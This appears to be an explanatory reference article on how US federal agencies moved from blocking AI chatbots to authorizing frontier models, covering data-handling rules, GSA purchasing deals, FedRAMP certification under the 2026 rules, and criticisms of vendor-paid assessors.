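# Security and oversight requirements for frontier AI models in government agencies

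## How agencies went from blocking chatbots to authorizing them

Security and oversight requirements for frontier AI models are the conditions a government agency sets before its staff may use one and the controls it keeps in place afterwards. They cover the security of the service that delivers the model, the information staff may type into it, the terms the vendor accepts and, increasingly, what the model may do without a person's approval. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In late 2026, these include the newest models in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. All are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and write text in response to a request, or prompt.

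Most of the American rules were written after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced many officials to the technology. Many agencies blocked it at first. By 2026 they were buying OpenAI's models for everyday work, and the reasons they gave for blocking ChatGPT explain much of what they now ask of vendors.

A chatbot only answers, while an *agent* is a model with tools and permissions that let it carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a request to use a tool (search a database, open a file, send an email), and ordinary software executes the request and returns the result as text. The model then picks its next step, and the process repeats until it finishes or something stops it. For example, a chatbot can help with overdue invoices only if a clerk pastes in the figures, whereas an agent can query the accounting system itself, draft the reminder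 letters and, if its permissions allow, send them. The blocks of 2023 and 2024 targeted chatbots, so the argument at the time was about the information put into them and the text they produced, and hardly at all about models taking actions.

### Grades of information, and who decides

US agencies sort information into three broad grades. Public information is anything the government has released or could release. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is material that law or policy requires agencies to protect even though it is not classified, such as tax records, medical files and companies' bids for contracts. Classified information is material whose disclosure would damage national security, and it is marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Many office documents don't fit neatly into any of these grades. A draft memo or internal email may have no formal marking even though the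 agency does not want it to leave the building or its systems.

Several bodies share the decision on whether staff may use a model. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, writes policy for the whole executive branch. In April 2025, it told agencies to draw up a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The history of these orders is in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order. It also houses FedRAMP, which reviews a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result.

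An agency's own *authorizing official*, not any of these bodies, gives it permission to run a particular system. This senior official signs an authorization to operate and thereby accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. The agency's chief information officer runs the network and can block websites. In 2023 blocking was the quickest option, and several agencies used it.

### The blocks and the reasons for them

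In an early risk determination, from March 2023, the Agriculture Department rated the impact of using ChatGPT as high (USDA, 2023). Its reviewers worried that employees would enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), proprietary government data, regulated data from the food and agriculture sector or confidential personal data. They also warned that the answers could mislead, since nobody in the federal government validated them. They recommended prohibiting ChatGPT on all of the department's networks and replacing it with "secure approved products". FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a survey of agency policies from early 2024, reports that interim guidance in October 2023 extended the prohibition to any official use of such tools by employees or contractors, and that the department set up a board to review proposed uses. OpenAI disputed the relevance of one software vulnerability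 that the reviewers had cited.

GSA's June 2023 block was the best reasoned of the group. In a letter to staff, GSA described two ways information could leak. Federal data typed into a public chatbot would be stored on a platform that nobody had authorized to hold it. The vendor might also train its model on that data, and the model might later reveal it to someone else. GSA therefore blocked outside chatbots from its network and devices, with exceptions for research and for harmless queries that used only public information. It barred staff from entering anything nonpublic, which included emails, internal conversations and unfinished work products as well as CUI.

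The National Archives and Records Administration gave much the same reason in May 2024. According to Federal News Network, Keith Day, the agency's chief information security officer, told staff that personal and corporate information was appearing in ChatGPT and similar services, and the agency called the risk to its data "unacceptable". Day cited "various media reports", which are weak evidence that one user's prompts were reaching another.

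A Space Force memo of September 29, 2023, barred personnel from using AI tools like ChatGPT on government computers without formal approval, citing "data aggregation risks" (Reuters, in KSL's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*). In security work, that phrase usually means that scattered facts, each harmless alone, can reveal something sensitive when combined, though Lisa Costa, the service's chief technology and innovation officer, did not explain it. Costa also named cybersecurity, data handling and procurement requirements (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* reports that the memo also raised doubts about whether anyone could trace or validate a model's answers.

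The Patent and Trademark Office was more concerned about quality. In April 2023, its chief information officer, Jamie Holcombe, banned the use of generative AI for work, citing the technology's "bias, unpredictability, and malicious behavior", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Patent Office Won’t Let Its Employees Use AI Tools* (2024). Examiners kept other AI tools, such as the "Similarity Search" feature in the office's own patent search software, which National Law Review's *AI Usage by USPTO Employees* (2024) cites as an approved tool.

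Other agencies gave less explanation. In FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*, Veterans Affairs cited July 2023 guidance that kept sensitive information out of unapproved systems, and confirmed that ChatGPT and similar services were unavailable on its network. In the same article, an Energy Department spokesperson described the department's temporary block as a chance to remind staff of existing policy and prepare for later use. The department was already making exceptions for business needs. The Social Security Administration blocked the technology on its devices and gave FedScoop no reason.

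Late in 2023, Homeland Security conditionally approved four commercial tools (ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2) for employees who sought approval and took training, and only for use with public information. GSA's policy allowed nearly the same information to be used, but only as an exception to a general ban.

Like Homeland Security, President Biden favored allowing chatbots by default. His October 2023 executive order on AI discouraged outright bans and told agencies to limit access where necessary, write guidelines for particular uses, protect their data and negotiate suitable terms of service with vendors. The order did not forbid agencies from blocking chatbots, and the National Archives announced a block six months later. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, when his administration was complaining that federal AI policy slowed adoption.

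### The argument for a ban, taken apart

No agency published its case as a formal argument, but the memos supply one. It has four premises:

1. The vendor may keep what staff type and reuse it, above all to train later models.
2. No contract prevents the vendor from doing so.
3. The model's answers are too unreliable for official work.
4. A block will in fact keep staff from using the tool.

If all four hold, a ban is sensible because it prevents a real leak and the agency gives up little of value. But some can hold when others don't.

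An employee who pastes CUI into a public chatbot puts it on a system that no authorizing official has accepted. For an agency bound by federal security rules, that alone is a breach, whatever the vendor does next. The further fear is that the text will be reused and surface in a stranger's conversation. That can happen only if the vendor trains on the prompt, the model memorizes it, and the stranger draws it out. The first of those steps was realistic in early 2023. By default, OpenAI trained its models on conversations from the consumer website that employees were using, and it gave users a way to opt out only that April. In March, it had stopped training by default on data from businesses that used its programming interface.

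That difference lies in the terms. An employee who signed up for ChatGPT in 2023 accepted a consumer agreement as a private person, and the agency was not a party to it. GSA recognized this weakness. Its letter barred putting proprietary GSA code into code-writing models unless the model's owner had an explicit policy never to retain the code or train on it. By early 2024, the State Department was negotiating changes to vendors' terms of service. An enterprise contract that forbids training on agency data removes the second premise and most of the first.

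A contract gives the agency a remedy if the vendor misuses data, but it doesn't show that the vendor can keep intruders out. In April 2023, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which neither approved nor banned ChatGPT, raised both security and data concerns in a memo, according to FedScoop's *USAID warned employees not to share private data on ChatGPT, memo shows*. Officials complained that language models had not been shown to comply with federal security requirements and that vendors had not been open about the data they collected. Resolving the first complaint requires a security review, which is the purpose of FedRAMP.

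An enterprise agreement does not make a model's answers more reliable, because the agency gets the same models the vendor sells to everyone else. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so unreliability is a weaker reason to block them than it was. It was never a strong reason for a ban, because users can ordinarily check a model's output before relying on it. GSA required users to review by hand any code or publishable text that a model had produced, and USAID wanted such text labeled as a model's output. The Patent Office's experience also suggests that blocking outside chatbots does not remove the need for oversight. The Commerce Department's inspector general tested two of the six AI tools the office was running itself and concluded, in *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight*, that the office needed to strengthen its governance of them.

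A network filter can block a website on office computers but not on personal phones, so GSA had to prohibit the use of personal devices for government work in the same letter. There is no direct evidence of how many people got around the 2023 blocks. The nearest figure comes from a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study, reported in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not sanctioned. Some employees evidently used unsanctioned tools even when approved ones were plentiful, and they were probably no more compliant when they had none. If so, the bans may have pushed some government data onto the consumer accounts they were supposed to keep it off.

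The argument also leaves out the drawbacks of a ban. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, objected to the Space Force's pause because he said any delay risked losing ground to China. His company, Ask Sage, sold the government access to these models, so he had a financial interest in the matter. But the risk was real, and it grew as the models got better.

The data memos, then, objected to the terms on which the technology first arrived. Most of that objection goes away if the terms change and someone checks the vendor's security. The doubts about answers and workarounds remain, and both are reasons to supervise use, which is easier for an agency that supplies the tool. The change could happen quickly. About a month after the National Archives banned ChatGPT, its managers were promoting Google's Gemini to staff as essential to their future work, according to a 404 Media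 report reposted on Slashdot. Employees at the presentation voiced concerns about how such tools would affect an archive's accuracy. By August 2026 the agency was advising the rest of the government on which prompts and outputs count as federal records, in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

(All of these blocks fell on American products. Bans on Chinese models such as DeepSeek rest on who controls the vendor, and better contract terms do not answer that.)

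### In-house chatbots

The first alternative to blocking chatbots was for an agency to run its own chat page. Staff log in to the page, which sends their prompts to a vendor's commercial model and returns the answers. The model is hosted in a cloud environment that the agency already has under contract. The agency controls who logs in, what the system stores and which data it may access.

Agencies were already testing AI models, or preparing to, while they still blocked chatbots. NASA was testing OpenAI's software through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Energy Department barred its staff from using ChatGPT, but it had agreements with Microsoft and Google and had opened a "sandbox", a closed environment for trying out models. The State Department was building a sandbox too, and later gave its employees an internal chatbot, StateChat. Homeland Security followed with DHSChat at the end of 2024.

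GSA's 2023 letter had already set requirements for such systems. A model that GSA ran itself required an assessment and an authorization to operate, like any other information system. It required *specific* authorization to handle personal information, have privileged access to GSA's systems, or transfer data to systems GSA had not authorized. The last two conditions hardly mattered for a chat page in 2023, but they are very relevant to agents.

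In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a shared platform on which other agencies could try several vendors' models at no charge. In October 2026, Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argued that GSA would do the "boring work" of acquisition and testing and spare each agency a months-long authorization process (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). The alternative, he said, was separate pilots in which agencies repeatedly solve the same problems in different ways.

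GAO counted the entries in the AI inventories that 11 agencies must file with OMB. Between 2023 and 2024 the total rose from 571 to 1,110, and the entries involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282, or from about 6% of the total to a quarter. The Defense Department is not included because it is exempt from the inventory requirement. The growth is real, but the counts overstate it because more than half of the 282 generative AI entries were not yet in use. For 84 of them the agency had only identified a need, and another 75 were in acquisition or development. About 61% of the generative AI entries concerned internal support work such as drafting, finding information and tracking programs. The bans on chatbots had mostly faded by then, but the rules behind them remained, and officials at 10 of the 12 agencies GAO consulted on obstacles said that existing federal policy, on data privacy for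 example, could hinder adoption.

### A dollar per agency

The larger change came through purchasing. On August 5, 2025, GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with pre-negotiated terms. A listing makes a product easy to buy, but one of the agency's own officials must still sign an authorization before the agency can run it.

The next day GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for $1 for a year. The agreement was part of OneGov, GSA's effort to negotiate with technology companies for the whole government instead of leaving each agency to bargain through resellers. In *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025), OpenAI offered its "leading frontier models" to the whole executive branch. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI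 to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the schedule price had been $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency.

At those prices, agencies hardly had to weigh the purchase. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders and that the technology, "or availability", had reached about 3.4 million people across government. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports more than 3.4 million *users*, but Smeltzer was describing access. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service and 1.3 million people on active military duty. The 3.4 million figure is close to their combined total, and they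 were probably not all using a chatbot.

Figures for actual use are harder to find, and most come from the organizations that sell or run the tools. OpenAI reported over 1 million government users, including those in state and local government. The military's separate platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users* (2026). These counts can't be added together because the same person may appear in more than one. Even on a cautious reading, agency security staff in 2026 were dealing with widespread use rather than a few curious employees whose access they could block.

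Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the low price was itself a danger. Tillipman expected the true costs of the deals to come later, as staff built their work around one product and agencies lost bargaining power. Little of this lock-in is technical. An agency could move its data to another vendor, but it would struggle to carry over months of habits, saved projects and prompts that people know will work. Federal purchasing rules warn against this kind of below-cost entry pricing for the same reason. The concern applies to safety as well as budgets, because agencies had addressed the reasons for the bans by getting vendors to accept better terms, and a customer who cannot leave is badly placed to insist on terms. Laura Stanton, then GSA's acting commissioner for federal acquisition, argued that agencies that buy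 separately end up with different terms, and that only a single negotiation uses the government's full bargaining power. Both can be right, since OneGov strengthened the government's position in the first negotiation but heavy use may weaken it in the next.

### What followed the promotional deals

The three agreements were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and each ended up somewhere different.

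OpenAI was the first to reach a new agreement, which GSA announced on September 10. It runs from October 1, 2026, through the end of 2028 and replaces the $1 price with a 50% discount on usage. Agencies pay for each token, a fragment of a word that the model processes or generates, with no platform fee or minimum order. The agreement includes GSA's AI terms on safeguarding government data. It also opens the discount to state, local and tribal governments, a potential market of about 23 million people by OpenAI's count (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

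Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month, then also moved to usage pricing in late October, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. Google kept its 47-cent price and extended the deal twice, first to November 15 and then to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). USAi stopped being free in September, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of running the models.

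So the models stayed, and nearly free access is ending for two of the three vendors. Paying by use spares an agency the cost of idle accounts, but it makes the bill hard to forecast. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports a complaint from Gartner, a research firm, that vendors do not make clear how they count and charge for tokens, and a warning from Tracy Woo, an analyst at its competitor Forrester, that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. Agents will make costs even harder to forecast, because an agent that takes fifty steps calls the model at least fifty times, often with the record of its earlier steps attached, while a question to a chatbot is one exchange. Google was already offering governments a preview of an agentic Gemini service in October 2026. An agency that pays by the token has a budgetary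 reason, as well as security reasons, to know what its agents are doing.

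## What a FedRAMP certification checks

An authorizing official considering ChatGPT or Gemini for an agency usually relies on security evidence that FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, has already collected. Until 2026, FedRAMP called its approval a "FedRAMP authorization". It complained that vendors frequently mistook this for a government-wide authorization to operate, when each agency's own official still had to sign one. The program now calls its approval a *certification*. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* points out that the statute defines a FedRAMP authorization as a kind of certification.

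A certification is FedRAMP's finding that a cloud service has completed a standard security assessment and that agencies have enough information to decide whether to grant it an authorization to operate. FedRAMP says in its account of the 2026 rules that it accepts no risk on anyone's behalf and that a certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is".

### From a listing to a signature

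A provider first applies for a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalog. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires the provider to show that agencies would use its service directly or as part of something else they use.

The provider then defines the scope of the assessment, meaning the products, features, servers and outside suppliers that will handle federal data. The later steps apply only within this scope, which can be narrower than the vendor's ordinary commercial service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, a help page, lists only the chat mode of ChatGPT on the web, and it tells customers whose software calls OpenAI's models to send those calls to a designated address. The certification would not cover an agency's use of the ordinary commercial service, even though the brand and perhaps the model were the same.

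Next, the provider gathers evidence that the service meets FedRAMP's security requirements, and an independent assessor examines that evidence. The assessor is a private firm that FedRAMP has approved but the provider hires and pays. FedRAMP expects assessors to summarize what they examined and how, where the service worked as described, where it failed or the result remained in dispute, and what risks a customer should know about. The provider includes the assessor's summaries in its own package, and the assessor checks that the provider hasn't changed their meaning.

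If FedRAMP is satisfied after reviewing the package, it certifies the service and marks it as certified in the Marketplace. An agency that wants the service reads the package, and its authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use. By law, agencies must presume that the package is adequate. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), they may not add requirements without a demonstrable need. They must still secure their own use of the service, for example by closing the accounts of departed staff on a certified chatbot.

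On the traditional path, an agency sponsored the vendor, carried out the first review and signed its own authorization before FedRAMP certified the service for other agencies. A vendor without a sponsor could not be certified. Most providers at the lower and middle levels can now apply directly to FedRAMP, but a service for the most critical systems still needs a sponsor.

### Written controls and live evidence

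The older route, known as Rev5, takes its requirements from the fifth revision of Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a specific safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. In 2023, FedRAMP set 156 controls for the Low level, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult. The provider explained how it met each one in a long document called the System Security Plan. FedRAMP says the route also typically forced companies to build a separate government edition of their product.

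FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, is for services built on cloud infrastructure that FedRAMP has already certified. Instead of the plan, the provider reports on *Key Security Indicators*, each of which states a security outcome in about a sentence. The provider must also run software that keeps checking whether its systems are in the intended state and reports the results. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators in ten groups. Five are listed as both optional and required, presumably for different classes of service.

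The drop from 323 controls to 46 indicators is smaller than it looks, because FedRAMP links the indicators back to the NIST catalogue and some of them cover many controls. The indicator on least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a task needs, relates to 52 controls and enhancements, 18 of which FedRAMP added to the mapping in October 2026. The change is mainly in the kind of proof. Under Rev5, a provider might write that managers review engineers' access every quarter, and an assessor would look for signs that they had. Under 20x, a program could query the access system every day and flag any account with more privileges than its role allows. FedRAMP says that certification should rest on what a provider has done, and that providers' plans "are not particularly relevant".

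Rev5 providers also have to make some similar changes. The 2026 rules replace their Word and Excel templates with structured files that software can read, and leave providers to set many values that FedRAMP used to prescribe.

### Four of the indicators

The least-privilege indicator requires a provider to use and keep reviewing access controls so that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". At a company that runs a chatbot, this should mean that a billing clerk can't open stored conversations and an engineer who maintains one database can't read the others.

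A second indicator, on *just-in-time* authorization, limits how long access lasts. An engineer who has to repair a server requests access and keeps it only until the job is done. This makes a stolen password much less useful to an attacker, because most of the time the account can't reach anything important. The indicator also covers accounts that belong to software, and a cloud service may have many of those.

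Two more indicators concern logs. Under the first, the provider keeps a list of the systems and types of event it will log, monitor and audit, and keeps checking that the logging happens, because it can fail without anyone noticing, for example when nobody connects a new server to the logging system. The second calls for central, "tamper-resistant" logging through a security information and event management system, which collects records from across the service. An intruder who controls one server can then erase the traces on that machine but not the copies held elsewhere.

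All four apply to the vendor's cloud service. They cover who at OpenAI or Google can reach an agency's data and whether the vendor would notice an intruder. They don't cover what permissions an agency should give an AI agent or what records of the agent's actions the agency should keep.

The indicators are also worded very generally. Of the 46, 35 require the provider to do something "persistently" or carry out "persistent" testing, and none contains a number. Much therefore depends on which measures each provider picks and whether the assessor accepts them. Some indicators can hardly be measured. One requires evidence that executives support the provider's security goals, and it is difficult to see how a script could check this.

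### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

In June 2026, FedRAMP gathered its requirements into one set, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, and made 20x generally available to providers after more than a year of pilots. The rules replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. Providers in a higher class must disclose more about their service, report more often and give faster notice of security incidents.

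| Class | Intended use | Older level | First notice of a serious incident | First notice of a lesser incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vendors entering the federal market | None | 6 hours (recommended) | 1 business day (recommended) |
| B | Light or small-scale use | Low | 6 hours | 1 business day |
| C | Services used across a whole agency | Moderate | 1 hour | 24 hours or 1 business day |
| D | Mission-critical systems | High | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

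FedRAMP insists that the classes are unrelated to how secure a service is, but *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still describes them as levels of security. In practice the two are somewhat related, since a company that has to disclose a lot has more reason to fix its weaknesses first.

Class A has the least demanding requirements. A provider can enter with a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit of how a company's security controls performed over a period of months. Once the provider has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026). An agency could therefore use a service for a year or more based on a commercial audit, if its authorizing official accepted that.

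The notice times come from FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, which grades incidents from N1 to N5. An N3 incident is likely to disrupt one agency, while an N5 is likely to be debilitating for more than one. The table counts N3 and above as serious. A provider that doesn't promptly grade an incident has to treat it as an N5. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers previously had one hour to report an incident of any severity. The new scheme is four times as fast for serious incidents in Class D, unchanged for those in Class C, and slower for all incidents in Class B. However, FedRAMP admitted in its *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) that most providers had not been following the old rule properly.

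The reporting deadline is counted from when the provider identifies an incident as reportable, and an intruder may have been inside for weeks by then. Fewer incidents are reportable, too. An incident now counts only if it affects, or is *likely* to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, whereas a potential loss used to be enough. A vendor would have to report one agency's conversations appearing in another agency's accounts, but it would record a morning-long chatbot outage on a status page that customers can check.

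Providers also send agencies a quarterly report that lists incidents, weaknesses they have decided to accept and major changes to the service. They do not have to announce routine changes. They give notice of an "adaptive" change, which adds no substantial new risk, within 10 business days of finishing it. They must give 30 business days' warning of a "transformative" change, which could alter an agency's view of the risk. The provider decides which category a change belongs to, including when the change is a new model.

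The rules take effect in stages. Most of the dates below come from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*; the December 2026 date comes from *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

- **July 4, 2026:** The rules take effect, and all new 20x applications must follow them.
- **December 7, 2026:** Providers must have adopted the rules on finding, fixing and reporting vulnerabilities.
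- **January 1, 2027:** The rules bind existing 20x services and new Rev5 applications.
- **June 11, 2027:** FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications.
- **February 1, 2028:** The last grace periods end, and any service that is not fully compliant loses its certification.
- **December 31, 2028:** The 2026 rules expire. Existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least this date.

For now, a vendor can get a new Class D certification, which is for the most demanding uses, only through Rev5 and with an agency sponsor. FedRAMP plans to pilot a 20x version in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027, shortly before Rev5 closes to newcomers. If the 20x version were delayed by a few months, vendors would have no way to apply for Class D unless FedRAMP moved Rev5's closing date.

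### Moving AI to the front of the queue

Before any of these rules were final, FedRAMP had already made an exception for chatbots. From August 18, 2025, it gave priority to AI services that offer "conversational AI engines" for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, according to FedRAMP (2025), a service had to meet five criteria:

1. It has the features large organizations expect: single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
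2. It guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected, and that anything a model learns from a customer's data will not leave that customer's environment without permission.
3. At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council of federal chief information officers specifically recommends it.
4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
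5. It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The second criterion addresses the fear behind the 2023 bans, that data would leak through training. The third and fourth have little to do with security and favor products that agencies already want and can easily buy. Priority let a vendor submit outside the normal window, with extra help from FedRAMP's staff before and after, but the vendor still had to meet the security requirements.

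ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the list, had no FedRAMP certification when GSA's $1 offer began in August 2025, so agencies that wanted to use it then had to rely on their own security reviews. OpenAI received priority in September, according to FedScoop, and planned to complete the 20x Low level by early November. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists the service as certified since January 9, 2026, about two months later than planned. This was presumably the Low certification, because OpenAI did not announce Moderate until April 27.

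ChatGPT received its Moderate certification a little over eight months after the priority scheme began, which is fast for FedRAMP, where one Microsoft product took nearly five years. The certification allowed OpenAI to offer agencies its most powerful models at the time, including GPT-5.5, "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions" (OpenAI, 2026). The certification dates from the pilot, and the service must comply with the 2026 rules from January 1, 2027, or FedRAMP will request corrective action.

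The Marketplace entry records only one agency authorization for ChatGPT. FedRAMP acknowledges that pilot services are widely used and that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Some agencies may have signed authorizations but not submitted them, and others may be using the service without one. The public record doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though agencies make the final decision by signing authorizations.

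### Gemini, Perplexity and Claude

FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry shows a 20x Class B certification from January 21, 2026, and two agency authorizations. Class B is weaker than ChatGPT's Class C, and Google tells customers that this certification covers minimally sensitive information that the government could release publicly. But the same product also has a High certification through the older route, as part of the Google Cloud services described in Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*. An agency that handles sensitive material can use Gemini if it sets the product up inside the boundary covered by the High certification, so the 20x class alone is not a sound basis for ranking the two vendors.

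Perplexity, which answers questions from live web searches and cites its sources, earned its 20x certifications one class at a time. In November 2025 it became the second company to receive priority, and FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* entry dated its Class B certification to February 1, 2026. Around the start of November 2026, it became the first company with a Class C certification under the full Consolidated Rules; ChatGPT's is a pilot certification. Will names GSA and the Agriculture Department as the agencies that can now use Perplexity. Both had restricted ChatGPT in 2023.

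FedRAMP lists Anthropic's 20x entry as "Initial Implementation" and not yet certified, with no class and no agency authorizations. Federal staff can still use Claude, because the pending entry covers only one way of buying it. Anthropic says that Claude Enterprise, its standard business product, has no FedRAMP authorization, but that customers can use the model at FedRAMP High through Claude for Government or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

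Will reports that by early November 2026, FedRAMP had issued seven Class A certifications, and its pilots had produced 12 in Class B and about as many in Class C. Nearly 100 more products had started the process. FedRAMP hopes to eventually certify thousands.

### Assessors who work for the vendor

In early 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft suite of email and office software for sensitive government work. The review began in 2020. FedRAMP's staff asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved between servers, but said they never received enough detail, even for email. They gave up in October 2023, after 480 hours of work. A new team restarted the review in 2024, got through two of the suite's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence" in the suite's overall security. FedRAMP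 still authorized it on December 26, 2024, and warned agencies about unknown risks.

Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and says the service passed a comprehensive technical review by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. The company also told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why reviewers who had seen Amazon's and Google's submissions couldn't follow Microsoft's.

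ProPublica's first general criticism is that vendors pay the firms that assess them, which gives those firms a reason to go easy so that they will be hired again. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the two firms that assessed GCC High, Coalfire and Kratos, told the program privately that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA says that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors and that assessors should report such problems in a formal finding. The arrangement is common, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not write in their reports, which suggests that it did not entirely trust those reports.

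FedRAMP's general reply to doubts about its rigor is that 20x produces stronger evidence. A Rev5 package described a system as it was, or as the vendor said it was, at the time of writing. Under 20x, a vendor's systems continually generate data about themselves in a form that FedRAMP and agencies can check with their own software. Will paraphrases the program's view that outcome measures have replaced "just a narrative paragraph" about a product's capabilities.

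If a vendor reports every week which accounts have privileged access, an assessor has less room to be lenient, and a customer could notice if the data changed suddenly after the audit. A continuous feed is also harder to fake than a demonstration. Federal prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud product's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal the state of the system during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

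But the vendor writes the programs that collect the evidence and decides what they measure. Under 20x, the assessor has to check that a script covers every server and that a passing result means what it appears to mean. The vendor still pays the assessor, so the conflict of interest remains, though it can affect less of the assessment. The GCC High dispute would also be hard to settle with indicators alone. A program can confirm that encryption is on for every system it is set up to check, but the reviewers wanted to know the whole route the data took and whether there were systems they hadn't been told about.

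ProPublica had earlier reported that Microsoft relied on engineers in China to help maintain government systems. The security plan Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention them, although the company says it told officials by other means. The omission supports FedRAMP's distrust of written plans. But none of the 46 indicators covers where a vendor's engineers live, so the new evidence could have omitted the same fact.

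### A small office and a long queue

The second criticism is that FedRAMP has too few people left to review anything closely. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut the program's staff and budget, and ProPublica found that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked for the program said it was now little more than a rubber stamp. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, April 2026) applied the same concerns to agencies' adoption of AI.

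FedRAMP has since been rebuilding its staff. Its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) invited job applications that May, and in July the program kept on a group of fellows from the US Digital Corps, a scheme for early-career technologists. Automation should also make each reviewer more productive, because software can check a package's format and completeness before anyone reads it.

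This may well be enough for routine work, but it would not be if many products needed the scrutiny that GCC High received. At 480 hours each, the nearly 100 products now in the 20x process would take nearly 48,000 hours, about a year's work for two dozen people. Most services are simpler than a Microsoft office suite, and some packages will be clear enough to approve quickly. Still, with thousands of products likely to come, FedRAMP must expect to examine only a few closely.

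Part of FedRAMP's answer is that close review is no longer its job. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP does not decide whether a service is secure enough but makes sure agencies have the information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the White House's 2024 memo on the program, objects that the public expects more of FedRAMP than paperwork. GSA's division of labor is coherent and matches the law's distinction between certification and authorization, but it assumes that agencies will read the evidence. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews, and FedRAMP was set up so that they would not each have to do one. Machine-readable evidence is an improvement only for agencies with staff who can build tools to read it.

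By late 2024, FedRAMP's own reviewers had found and documented the problems with GCC High. They still recommended authorization, largely because agencies already depended on the product and a refusal would have disrupted their work. Better evidence would not have changed that, so neither of the criticisms above fully explains the outcome.

The same pressure could easily build around AI. Agencies could buy ChatGPT five months before FedRAMP certified it, and Class A lets other vendors win federal customers before they face a fuller assessment. The 2026 rules are stricter on paper than the old practice. FedRAMP says it will grant no extensions when the grace periods end and will publicly revoke the certification of any service that falls short, but it has not yet had to revoke certification for a product with a million government users.

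## Why certifying a service does not vet the model inside it

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a vendor can put a new model into a certified service without applying for a new certification. An authorizing official who studies the security package in spring may find staff using a different model by summer.

People who call a product like ChatGPT "approved" often treat two separate questions as one. *Service security* is whether the service protects the data agencies put into it and resists intruders. *Model behavior* is whether the model does what its users intend. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a chatbot can invent a legal precedent even when its connection is perfectly encrypted.

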